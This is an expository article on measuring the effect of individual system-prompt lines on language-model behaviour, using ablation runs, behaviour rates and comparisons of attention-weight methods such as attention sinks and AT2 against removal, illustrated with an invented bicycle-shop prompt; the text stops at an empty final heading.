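# Measuring which lines of a system prompt change a language model's behaviour

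## What it means for one line to change behaviour

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that an operator gives a language model before any user message. The operator is whoever builds a product on the model, such as a shop, a bank or a software company. Users normally do not see the system prompt, but the model processes it along with each of their messages. Microsoft's *System prompt engineering*, a guide for designers, lists what a system prompt can govern, including the assistant's role, its tone, the format of its replies and what it should avoid. A system prompt is also called a system message, system instruction or meta-prompt.

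System prompts tend to grow. Giampieri (2026), in *Cortex*, describes this growth in the text files that steer coding agents. A developer who has to make the same correction twice writes it down as a line, and the line stays. Often its only test is that someone saw it work once. Some of these lines do nothing, and a few do unexpected damage. xAI traced offensive posts by its chatbot Grok in July 2025 to a handful of prompt lines, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* links a line that limited reply length to a 3% drop on one evaluation of its coding tool.

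Researchers find out what a line does by removing it and seeing what changes, which they call an ablation. The prompt below is an invented example for a bicycle shop's support assistant. Each numbered line is one instruction that the shop could remove without breaking the others.

1. You are the support assistant of a bicycle shop.
2. Answer in at most 80 words.
3. Keep replies short.
4. Never promise a refund.
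5. If a customer reports an injury, refer them to a person.
6. Be friendly.

Neither reading the prompt nor running a single test conversation can show whether line 3 is redundant, line 6 is harmless, or line 4 is important, even though they look that way.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters for its Claude models. At each step the model computes a score $z$ for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the $K$ scores into probabilities. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) gives it in this form:

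$$P(i)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. The software draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then computes new scores for the next position.

Suppose the bicycle assistant has written "We can offer you a" and only two tokens can come next: "replacement", with a score of 2, and "refund", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27%. Halving the temperature changes them to 88% and 12%, and doubling it changes them to 62% and 38%. The model conditions everything that follows on the token drawn, so one draw can decide whether the customer is promised a refund. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes the same effect in generated code, where two completions of one prompt may differ by a renamed variable or by the entire algorithm.

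Setting the temperature to 0 makes the software always take the highest-scoring token, which can hide replies that users would see at a higher temperature. In the two-token example, "refund" never appears at temperature 0, but a shop whose assistant runs at temperature 1 would see it in 27% of replies. Sources also differ on whether the setting removes all randomness. *Beyond Pass@k* treats the output at temperature 0 as deterministic, while Real Python warns that results are still not fully reproducible. Some current models do not offer the choice. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), a request to Claude Haiku 5.5 that sets the temperature can return an error.

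A run is one sampled response or, for a multi-step agent, one complete session. Runs of the same prompt can differ, so a prompt has a behaviour rate, which is the probability that a run shows the behaviour being scored. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) treats a single response as one realisation of a random variable. Its procedure is to run the task $N$ times with the same model, prompt and sampling settings, and with no shared context between runs. If $n$ of the $N$ runs show the behaviour, the estimated rate is $n/N$.

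One run gives a poor estimate of that rate. Giampieri cites a result from τ-bench, a benchmark that includes retail customer-service tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o solved about three in five tasks on a single attempt, but fewer than a quarter on every one of eight attempts. A single success on one of these tasks would therefore show little more than that the rate is above zero.

### The effect of a line

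An arm is one version of the prompt under test. To measure line 4, the shop needs two arms, the full prompt and the prompt without line 4. The effect of the line is the difference between their behaviour rates:

$$\text{effect}=p(\text{with line})-p(\text{without line})$$

In a hypothetical example, if the assistant promises a refund in 12% of runs without line 4 and in 2% of runs with it, the line's effect is −10 percentage points, a reduction the shop wanted. The shop can also measure a line's effect on behaviour the line doesn't mention. For instance, it could test whether line 2, the 80-word limit, makes the assistant less likely to refer injured customers to a person, which might well matter more than the effect on refund promises.

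Real effects can be very large. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes an experiment by Xu and Wu on coding agents whose instruction file was out of date and no longer matched the code. Adding one sentence raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%, an effect of about 87 points. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested an instruction to begin every function with the comment "// @tracked", which no model would do by accident. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 67.7% of functions when a 250-line configuration file contained the instruction, and in 0 of 524 functions when there was no file. Strictly, 67.7 points is the effect of the whole file, but it is probably close to the effect of the one instruction, because it is hard to see what else in the file could have produced that comment.

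The definition averages the scores before subtracting them, and this order matters. In an early experiment of this kind, Hackmann, Mahmoudian and colleagues (2024, *Word Importance Explains How Prompts Affect Language Model Outputs*) masked one word of a system prompt at a time, sampled three outputs per prompt, and instead averaged the *absolute* differences between the scores of masked and unmasked outputs. This loses the direction of the change. The result also stays above zero for a word that does nothing, because two runs under identical prompts differ too. For a yes-or-no behaviour with the same rate $p$ in both arms, two independent runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 50% when $p$ is one half, even though the difference between the two rates is zero.

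### Which inputs, which model, which other lines

The number in the definition holds only for a particular set of inputs, a particular model, and particular other lines in the prompt. A claim that doesn't state all three is vague enough to be wrong.

Take the inputs first. For $M$ test inputs $u_1,\dots,u_M$, the effect is an average:

$$\text{effect}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\bigl[p(u_j,\text{with line})-p(u_j,\text{without line})\bigr]$$

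Line 5 of the bicycle prompt concerns injuries. Suppose that when a customer reports one, the line raises the rate of referral to a person from 40% to 95%, an effect of 55 points. If one message in a hundred reports an injury and the line changes nothing elsewhere, its average effect over all messages is 0.55 points, which a test on ordinary traffic would almost certainly miss. Both figures are correct, but for different inputs. An average can also hide effects that cancel, for instance when a line raises the rate on complaints and lowers it on questions about opening hours. A claim that a line matters, or doesn't, therefore has to specify the inputs. In McMillan's experiment, compliance varied greatly with the kind of task. The agent added the comment in 84.4% of functions when it built a button component and in 45.1% when it reworked an existing sidebar. The rate without the file was zero,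 so the effect differed between the tasks as much as compliance did.

The condition about the model means that a result can't be assumed to hold for the next release. Giampieri tested the same set of four added instructions on two models. The instructions raised Claude Haiku 4.5's pass rate on the relevant tasks by 66.7 points. The gain for the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 was 5.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from −2.8 to +13.9, so the instructions may have had no effect. Sonnet 5 already followed most of the conventions without being told to. A larger model can also respond more to an instruction than a smaller one. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026), two small models were given the system prompt "answer only in French", and the smaller one produced text fully in French in 31% of samples, compared with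 84% for the larger.

"The model" has to include its settings and the software around it. McMillan found 82.0% compliance with Claude Opus 4.7 and 54.9% with Opus 4.6, but the newer model needed a newer version of the command-line tool, which switched on a different thinking mode. McMillan therefore does not attribute the difference to the model.

A line's effect depends on the other lines in the prompt, which is the condition people most easily forget. If the shop deletes line 3 ("Keep replies short") while line 2 still caps replies at 80 words, reply length may not change at all, but line 3 might shorten replies a good deal in a prompt without line 2. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) gives a small example. A model had to label online comments, with or without a system prompt that allowed only the answers True and False. When the prompt held no worked examples, nearly all answers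 broke the format unless the instruction was there. With two or four examples, more answers kept to the format without the instruction, so adding it made less difference.

Another line in the prompt can prevent researchers from measuring a line's effect. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, replayed past mistakes of coding agents with and without the rules written to prevent them. One rule was about estimating how long a job would run. Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined the estimation task in all six runs because a separate rule told it to put off non-essential work when a deadline was near. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether the estimation rule had any effect when those other lines were in the prompt.

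### Four things people mean by "the line works"

People who say that a line works may be making any of four claims, and only one of them is about the line's effect.

People who say a line changes behaviour may mean that the model can quote the line or agrees to follow it. This is weak evidence that the model will follow it. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) studied instructions about how to carry out a task, which models tend to promise to follow. Over 900 sessions, compliance ranged from 0% for an instruction about reading files to 97% for one about keeping an audit trail.

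People who say a line changes a model's behaviour may mean that the model attends to it, in the technical sense that the model's internal attention weights are high for the line's tokens. Hackmann and colleagues note that a word can have high attention without influencing the property of interest in the output.

When people say that a line changes behaviour, they most often mean that the output complies with it. Usama and Chang (2026) observe in *The System Prompt Illusion* that people generally judge system prompts this way. Measuring compliance requires only one experimental condition, the full prompt. If the line asks for replies under 80 words, the researcher runs the full prompt and counts the replies under that length. But the count includes replies that would have been that short without the line.

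The remaining claim is that the output would have been different without the line. That is the effect, and it needs the second arm.

A model can comply with a rule that has no effect on its behaviour. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested a rule that told an agent to check the newest entry in a log before quoting a decision. Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the newest entry first in all three runs with the rule and all three without it, so the estimated effect is zero. Three runs per arm are too few to exclude a real effect, since a behaviour that occurs half the time will appear in all three runs one time in eight. But someone who looked only at the runs with the rule would have had no reason to doubt that it worked. The estimation rule also made no difference when it was tried again on the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which overestimated by a factor of two or more in two of three runs both with and without the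 rule.

*ICLWorld* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents pick up rules from their context, shows how a model can comply perfectly with a rule that has no effect on its behaviour. Without the rules, agents rarely succeeded, and the few successes were coincidences. In one Minesweeper task, the model took the first safe cell in reading order, which happened to be what the missing rule required on all three boards. The benchmark also includes several versions of some rules. In the number puzzle 2048, models succeeded far more often when the rule was to maximise the score, which players usually try to do anyway, than when it was to keep the largest tile in a corner.

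Ranking prompt lines by compliance can therefore mislead, because the top lines may be there only because they ask for what the model does by default. "Be friendly" would probably score close to 100% in the bicycle shop, yet it is the line customers seem least likely to miss if it were removed. *The Compliance Gap* reports 97% for audit trails, which may also reflect default behaviour, since the paper attributes the result to training that already rewards detailed, helpful output of that sort.

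A low compliance rate can also be misleading. If a model never answers in French unless asked, an instruction to do so that it follows in 31% of samples has an effect of 31 percentage points, even though it fails more often than it succeeds. The effect of a line that asks for a behaviour cannot exceed the compliance rate, because the rate without the line cannot be negative. The two are equal only when the behaviour never occurs without the line, which is why McMillan's artificial comment was a convenient test.

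### The steps of the measurement

To measure a line's effect, an experimenter chooses a behaviour and decides beforehand how small a change would be too small to matter. They collect inputs on which the line could make a difference and write two versions of the prompt, identical except for the line. They run every input many times with each version, starting each run afresh, and score all the runs by the same rule. They then subtract one version's rate of the behaviour from the other's and calculate a credible interval for the difference, which is a range that contains the true effect with a stated probability. Finally, they decide whether to keep, rewrite or delete the line, and they repeat the measurement when the model changes.

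## Why a high attention weight does not show that a token matters

Developers who want to know which lines of a prompt a model uses can look at its attention weights, which give every token of the prompt a number between 0 and 1. This number looks like a measure of importance, but the way it is calculated shows why it can't be read as one. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, suspect that attention weights appeal to people partly because they conveniently provide such a number for every token.

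### One attention head, step by step

Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each layer the model holds one vector, a list of numbers, for every token. A layer contains several attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. This makes it a natural place to look for the influence of a prompt line.

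A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query $q$ of the current token with the key $k_i$ of each token up to and including the current one. The result is a score, where $d$ is the length of the key vectors:

$$s_i=\frac{q\cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Softmax, the function that also produces the probabilities of the next token, turns the scores into attention weights:

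$$a_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The weights are positive and sum to 1. The head's output is the average of the value vectors $v_i$ under these weights:

$$o=\sum_i a_i v_i$$

The query and the keys determine how much of each token's value vector goes into the head's output. Another matrix converts this output to the format of the layer, and the model adds the result to the current token's vector.

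An attention heat map plots the weights $a_i$ but not the value vectors. Each row is a current token, each column is an earlier token, and a darker cell means a larger weight. Because every row sums to 1, a cell shows only a token's share of that row's attention. Adding up the shares of all the tokens in a line favours long lines. If a head spread its attention evenly over a 100-token prompt, a line of 20 tokens would receive 20% and a line of four tokens 4%, regardless of their content.

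### What deleting a token does to the output

Suppose someone deletes token $j$ from the prompt, and assume for now that the scores and values of the other tokens stay the same. Softmax now divides by a smaller sum, so each remaining weight grows from $a_i$ to $a_i/(1-a_j)$. The new output is

$$o'=\frac{o-a_jv_j}{1-a_j}$$

and subtracting the old output gives the effect of the deletion:

$$o'-o=\frac{a_j}{1-a_j}\,(o-v_j)$$

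The attention weight determines only the first factor. The second factor is the difference between the head's output and the token's value vector. If that difference is zero, deleting the token does not change the head's output, however large the token's weight.

This example uses the bicycle shop's prompt with invented numbers. Suppose that a higher number in one direction of the output makes the assistant less likely to promise a refund. Token A is "assistant" from line 1, token B is "Never" from line 4, and token C is "friendly" from line 6. Their exponentiated scores are 14, 1 and 5, which sum to 20, so their weights are 0.70, 0.05 and 0.25. With the values below, the head's output in that direction is 0.70 + 0.45 − 0.15 = 1.00.

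| Token | Weight | Value | Weight × value | Output after deletion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "assistant" | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B, "Never" | 0.05 | 9.0 | 0.45 | 0.58 | −0.42 |
| C, "friendly" | 0.25 | −0.6 | −0.15 | 1.53 | +0.53 |

A heat map would show "assistant" as by far the darkest cell, with 14 times the weight of "Never". Deleting "Never" lowers the output by 42%, but deleting "assistant" leaves it at exactly 1.00, because the weights of the other two tokens grow and the weighted average of their values is also 1.00.

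The same formula works for a whole line. The weight $a_j$ becomes the sum of the weights of the line's tokens, and $v_j$ becomes the average of their value vectors, weighted by attention.

Serrano and Smith (2019) did this to trained text classifiers in *Is Attention Interpretable?*. They set one attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and ran the classifier's final layer again. They rescaled because the output would otherwise shrink towards zero in a way that never happened during training. Rescaling matters in the example, too. If someone set the weight of "assistant" to zero and left the other weights alone, the output would fall from 1.00 to 0.30, and "assistant" would look like the most important token. Deleting the word from the prompt rescales the weights automatically, since softmax always makes the remaining weights sum to 1.

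### Weighting attention by the size of the value

An obvious fix is to multiply each weight by the length (norm) of its value vector. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed this in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, using the value vector after the head's final matrix has converted it. They applied the measure to BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, on 992 Wikipedia passages. Earlier researchers had found that BERT's heads give very large weights to [SEP], a marker that separates two pieces of text. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the marker's vectors were so short that it contributed little. Across nearly 35 million of these vectors, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so heads that gave the marker more weight tended to have shorter vectors for it. For ordinary words, the correlation was close to zero (−0.06).

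Conversely, a token with a low attention weight can add a lot to the output if its value vector is very long. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports such tokens and gives the example of a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20, which adds twice as much to the output as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1.

Multiplying the weight by length is an improvement because it measures how much a token adds to the output, but it still doesn't measure what would happen without the token. In the bicycle example, the products rank the tokens "assistant", "Never", "friendly", while the changes after deletion rank them in reverse. "Friendly" contributes only −0.15, but deleting it removes a low number and shifts its quarter of the attention to tokens with higher numbers.

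### Tokens that collect attention without content

Trained models give much of their attention to tokens that mean almost nothing. Barbero and colleagues found that in a typical prompt, almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B goes to the first token, a marker for the beginning of the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), who introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, trace the effect to the rule that a head's attention weights must sum to 1. Even when no earlier token is relevant, the weight has to go somewhere, and the first tokens are suitable because every later token can attend to them. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the beginning marker. The marker's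 value vector is the shortest and the apostrophe's is the longest, so when the weight on the marker is high, the head adds almost nothing to the output.

The first token's large share of attention has little to do with the content of the text. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted the heads that gave the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on average. In LLaMA3-8B, 99% of heads did so on natural text and 91% on sequences of random tokens. The share of such heads on natural text was almost the same in the chat version of the model as in the base version. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) created such attention sinks at positions of their choice, either by changing which tokens could attend to which or by increasing the variance of a token's vector.

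Deleting a sink can still severely damage a model's predictions, as the deletion formula predicts. If a token has a weight of 0.8 and a value of zero, deleting it multiplies the head's output by five, because the other weights grow from a total of 0.2 to 1. Xiao and colleagues ran Llama-2-13B on a long book. When it could attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, the perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, which suggests that the model relied on having tokens at the start but that their content hardly mattered.

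A large weight on a prompt's opening words may therefore reflect only their position. If the shop deletes the first line, other tokens can become sinks. Some sinks aren't part of the operator's text at all. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, found that the first three tokens all acted as sinks in DeepSeek-14B. One was the beginning marker, and the other two came from the chat template, the fixed text that software wraps around each message. The model also had weaker sinks much further into the text, for example at position 1,120, though not every model family had these later sinks. These tokens behaved normally up to layer 22 and then began to collect attention. They were usually uninformative, so a dark cell in the middle of a prompt can also be a sink.

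Sinks can't all be ignored as empty, either. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, measured the first token's value vector in five open models and found it 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical one. But it also tended to point slightly away from the others, so it can still shift the output a little. In image generators, tokens with no content of their own can even carry the meaning of the prompt. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that 76% of the attention from image to text went to five template tokens that follow the user's prompt, and concludes from interventions that these tokens store information about the prompt. A heat map doesn't show whether a head is idle or reading this stored information.

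### From one head to a whole model

A large model has hundreds or thousands of attention heads, so a heat map usually shows either one head or an average over many. An average can hide heads that have opposite effects. Suppose two heads each give "refund" a weight of 0.6, but one makes a refund promise more likely and the other makes it less likely by the same amount. Their average weight is 0.6, but their combined effect on the promise is zero.

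Heads also differ in function. Kobayashi and colleagues studied a system that translates German into English. When it had just written "a" and was about to write "student", earlier layers attended to "ein" (German for "a") and later layers attended to "Schüler" (German for "student"). Averaging over the layers would mark both words but hide this difference. Mudarisov and colleagues sorted heads by the position that contributed most to their output. This was the current token in only 5.8 to 17.2% of heads, depending on the model. The other heads either drew mainly on the first token or had no preferred source.

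Residual connections also carry information between layers by adding each layer's input to its output. A token's vector therefore keeps what it held before, even if no head attends to that token again. If a head copied the word "Never" into the current token's vector at layer 3, a heat map of layer 20 may show no attention to "Never" even though the word still has an influence.

The vectors at later tokens also contain information from earlier ones. By the middle of the model, the vector at the last word of the customer's message may contain much of the information in line 4. Bastings and Filippova object to attention as a measure of importance because a weight describes one point in the computation, where the vectors may already have mixed in information from other inputs. Suppose that in one layer the last word of the message attends to "Never" with a weight of 0.6. In the next layer, the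 position that produces the answer attends to that last word with a weight of 0.5 and to "Never" with a weight of zero. "Never" can still affect the answer through the last word, even though the second layer's heat map shows a weight of zero for it.

Barbero and colleagues derived a bound on how strongly a small change to one token can affect another token's final vector. It multiplies the attention weights along each path between the two tokens and adds up the products over all paths, with an allowance for residual connections. For two tokens ten positions apart in a model with 32 layers, there are about 1.1 billion paths, even if all the heads in a layer count as one. Each cell of an attention heat map shows the weight for a single step on some of those paths. The bound is only an upper limit, and its derivation leaves out how a change to a token alters the attention weights.

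The deletion formula makes a similar simplification by assuming that other tokens' scores and values stay the same. Tokens before the deleted one keep their keys and values, because a token in these models can't receive information from later ones. But later tokens may have absorbed some of the deleted token's content, so their vectors, and therefore their keys and values, can change from the second layer on. The query can change too. The formula is exact for one head under its assumption, but it can't predict how the model's answer will change.

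### One pass cannot show the other

Measuring a line's effect requires comparing runs with the line to runs without it. An attention weight comes from a run in which the line is present, so even a perfect account of the full prompt would not show what the model would have done without that line. The assistant may attend strongly to "friendly" in line 6 when it writes a greeting, yet write an equally warm greeting if the line is removed. Kadem and Zheng (2026) draw this distinction in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, where they say that a picture of attention is mainly a factual explanation of what the model attended to, whereas removing a component gives a counterfactual one.

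In *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) make the stronger claim that attention weights cannot give causal explanations at all. They rely on the philosopher James Woodward's account, in which a causal explanation has to show what would have happened if things had been different. This requires a surgical intervention, which changes one variable while the other relevant variables stay fixed. They argue that such an intervention on attention is impossible because the weights depend on the layers before them, so the system to be explained includes those layers too. Scrambling the weights while leaving the rest of the model unchanged separates parts that were learned together.

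Experiments on attention heads suggest that this claim is too strong. Kadem and Zheng report that Michel and colleagues set the output of one head at a time to zero in BERT, which has 144 heads, and measured the loss of accuracy. A transformer computes its layers in order, so this does not change earlier layers or the other heads in the same layer. Any change in later parts of the model comes from the intervention, so the experiment seems to isolate the head's effect very precisely.

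Grimsley and colleagues would probably reply that the later parts should stay fixed too. In one of their diagrams, variable D affects H only through other variables, and they conclude that no surgical intervention can explain the link, since holding those variables fixed would block it. But a light switch also works only through the wiring, and flipping it is still a good way to test whether it controls the lamp. An experimenter has to hold the other routes to the effect fixed, but can let the steps through which the cause acts change. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* takes this more permissive view and recommends varying a model's components systematically to isolate causes. Its main tool is the interchange intervention, which replaces a component's value in one run with its value from a run on a different input.

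Part of the objection is right, because interventions on attention can be hard to interpret. Setting a head to zero can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, so accuracy may drop because that state is unusual. Some researchers substitute the head's average output instead, which Kadem and Zheng think reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Later components can also compensate for a missing head, and two heads that do the same job can each look unnecessary when only one is missing. These difficulties don't support Grimsley and colleagues' claim that interventions on attention are impossible. Their narrower conclusion, that attention weights *alone* cannot explain behaviour causally, seems right to the extent that a weight is only an observation.

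Even a clean intervention on an attention head shows only what that head does. The shop wants to know what line 4 does, and the line may act through many heads at once. The right test is to delete the line and let the model compute everything else as it normally would. This changes all of those heads together, so it is a poor way to study any single head, but it measures the effect of the line.

In many cases the shop couldn't look at attention anyway. Bastings and Filippova point out that extracting attention requires access to a model's internals, and a business that uses a closed model through an interface only sends and receives text. It could draw heat maps for an open model instead, but they would describe a different model. Giampieri's results show how much the effect of the same instructions can differ between two models. Deleting a line and running the prompt again requires no access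 beyond what the shop already has.

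## How attention, internal measures and self-reports compare with removal

Testing a 250-line prompt by removing one line at a time takes 25,100 runs at 100 runs per arm, and the tests must be repeated for each new model. Researchers have therefore tried signals that take less computation: attention weights, changes in the model's internal representations, and the model's own answer when asked what influenced it. Removal is the standard for judging all three, since a good substitute should pick out the same lines.

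### The 2019 debate about attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention with the effect of deleting single words. They trained small networks to classify texts, answer questions about a passage and judge how one sentence relates to another. Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions, with an attention layer on top. They deleted each word in turn and ranked the words by how far the output probabilities moved. They also ranked the words by gradient, which estimates how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word.

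Kendall's τ compares two rankings by taking the share of word pairs that both put in the same order and subtracting the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and unrelated rankings have a τ of about 0. The table gives the average τ for some of the tasks, with a range where the average differed between the classes the model could predict.

| Task | Attention and deletion | Attention and gradient | Attention and gradient, simpler network |
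|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 0.30–0.31 | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Posts about hockey or baseball | 0.05–0.14 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hospital notes, diabetes or not | 0.38–0.44 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 |
| Questions that need two facts | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| Relation between two sentences | 0.43–0.44 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 |

A τ of 0.30 means that attention and deletion put about 65% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. Noise alone doesn't explain this weak agreement. Most words in a long review hardly matter, so their order is close to arbitrary, and τ may therefore understate how useful attention is. But deletion and gradients ranked the same unimportant words, and their τ with each other was on average more than 0.2 higher than the τ between attention and deletion.

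A better explanation, suggested by the last column, is that a BiLSTM mixes information between words before the attention layer, as transformers do at every layer. Attention agreed with the gradients much more closely in the simpler network, which processes each word separately before that layer.

Jain and Wallace also tested whether different attention weights would have led to a different prediction. In one example, the model correctly classified a film review as negative, with an output of 0.01, and attended strongly to "waste". They found another set of weights that highlighted different words, including "was", and left the output at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. They could construct such alternatives very often. They argue that a heat map of attention weights can't identify the word responsible for a prediction if a very different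 heat map gives the same prediction.

Serrano and Smith gave attention an easier test in the same year. They erased vectors at the attention layer, so the attention weights only had to predict the importance of the vectors being averaged, not of the original words. Their networks sorted Yahoo questions by topic and predicted the ratings of reviews on IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. Erasing the vector with the highest weight usually changed the output more than erasing a random one. When it didn't, the two vectors tended to have similar weights.

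The size of the effect was much harder to predict. Even when the top item's weight exceeded the random item's by 0.4, erasing one often had almost the same effect as erasing the other. In more than 80% of texts in each of the four datasets, erasing the top item didn't change the classifier's decision. This surprised Serrano and Smith, because these networks typically attended to ten or fewer sentences. They suggest that texts often repeat the evidence, so that a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it.

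They then erased items in ranked order, highest first, until the decision flipped. With a good ranking, this should take few erasures. Attention often did better than a random order, but the gradient ranking did better still. In 10 of the 16 models that mixed information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than attention for more than half of the test texts.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace later in 2019 with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They mainly objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights separately for each text while the rest of the network stayed frozen, so a trained network might never produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed a harder test, training a whole network to make the same predictions with different attention. They also replaced the learned attention with equal weights and found that performance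 hardly fell on some datasets, which makes those datasets poor tests of whether attention explains a model's decisions. They added that finding a second explanation for a prediction doesn't prove the first one wrong.

These objections weaken the experiment with alternative weights. They weaken the comparison with deletion much less, since it tests whether the model's actual attention weights identify the words whose removal matters. That comparison is the relevant one for prompt lines, and in it attention was poor at identifying those words.

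Most of the models studied in this debate were recurrent text classifiers with one or two attention layers that output a single label. A modern language model has hundreds of heads and writes whole replies, so the τ between attention and deletion in a bicycle shop's assistant probably won't be exactly 0.30. It could be lower, because there are more layers in which information can mix, or higher, if some heads are much more informative than others.

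*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) makes a narrower case for attention. It argues that the formal arguments against attention are mistaken. It isolates the components of the attention weights that affect the output, which it calls efficient attention, and argues that they play a causal role in tasks that require context. Even if this is right, an ordinary heat map can still mislead, because it shows all the weights, including those that have no effect.

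### Calibrating attention against removal

If some heads are informative and others aren't, an experimenter can use removal to find out which to trust. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) do this with a method called AT2 in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. In one of their examples, Phi-3.5-mini answers a question about field goals in an American football report. One head in layer 19 attends to the three distances that the answer mentions, while a head in layer 6 and another in layer 25 attend to parts of the report that seem unrelated to the answer. Averaging all the heads would mix the useful signal with the irrelevant ones.

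AT2 gives each head a coefficient $\theta_h$, which measures how much to rely on that head. The score of a piece of text $s$, such as a prompt line, is

$$w(s)=\sum_h \theta_h\,A_h(s)$$

where $A_h(s)$ is the total attention that head $h$ gives to the tokens of $s$, averaged over the tokens of the reply.

Suppose one attention head gives line 1 of the bicycle prompt a weight of 0.7 and line 4 a weight of 0.1, while another gives them 0.1 and 0.6. A plain average puts line 1 ahead, 0.40 to 0.35. If the heads are instead weighted by learned coefficients of 0.1 and 2, the ranking reverses, with line 1 scoring 0.27 and line 4 scoring 1.21.

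The coefficients come from removal experiments. Cohen-Wang and colleagues take a prompt and the model's reply to it, hide each piece of the prompt with probability one half, and recompute the probability of the same reply. They do this with 32 random selections for each of 2,000 training examples. AT2 predicts each result by adding up the scores of the pieces that remain visible, and training adjusts the coefficients to make these predictions correlate as strongly as possible with the reply's measured log-odds.

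Training AT2 requires about 64,000 forward passes (single runs of a text through the model). Scoring the prompt for a new reply then takes less than half the time of one forward pass. Fitting a separate set of scores to removal experiments on each reply needs at least 32 passes per reply for similar accuracy, so AT2 takes less computation overall after about 2,000 replies. The savings come with prompts of hundreds of lines. AT2 would hardly be worthwhile for the six-line bicycle prompt, since the shop can hide each line in turn and recompute the probability of a given reply in six extra passes.

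Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on news summaries and three question-answering datasets, using 400 test examples from each. They measured how far the probability of the reply fell when they removed the five highest-scoring pieces, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual probabilities when they removed random selections. On both measures, AT2 performed about as well as the direct method with many removals and consistently better than gradients or average attention. Average attention was especially poor for Phi-3.5-mini, which makes AT2's success on that model more convincing. AT2 used the same attention weights, with coefficients to determine which heads to rely on.

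Coefficients fitted to a general set of instructions did about as well as those fitted to the task at hand, and coefficients fitted to single tokens also worked for whole sentences. In another experiment, AT2 could trace a final answer from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B back to sentences in the model's reasoning.

A 2026 study of reasoning text supports the same conclusion. In *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, Singh and Hakkani-Tür pruned chains of reasoning by repeatedly removing the tokens whose deletion least reduced the model's likelihood. Attention scores predicted the order in which the tokens were removed.

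This evidence supports using attention to rank prompt lines, but an AT2 score is not the same as a line's effect on behaviour. AT2 predicts the probability of one exact reply, whereas the shop cares about a behaviour. Without "Be friendly", the assistant might still refuse a refund but in different words, so line 6 could get a high score without affecting refunds. A score of 1.21 also can't be converted into percentage points, because correlation ignores scale and doubling every score would fit the experiments equally well.

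The training experiments also hide about half of the prompt at a time, so they often test line 3 without line 2, which may make line 3 look more important than it is in the full prompt. Finally, documents and reasoning mostly supply facts for an answer, while a system prompt is mostly standing rules. An attention head that is good at finding the source of a number may be bad at finding the rule that stopped the model from making a promise.

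Calibrated attention is therefore best used as a first ranking to decide which lines to test by removal. With a 250-line file, a developer could test the top 30 lines and a random 20 of the others. At 100 runs per arm, this takes 5,100 runs instead of 25,100. A large effect among the random 20 would mean that the ranking misses lines that matter. Even if none of the 20 had an effect, up to about one in seven of the low-ranked lines still could, so the developer shouldn't delete the untested lines just because they rank low.

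### Changes in internal representations

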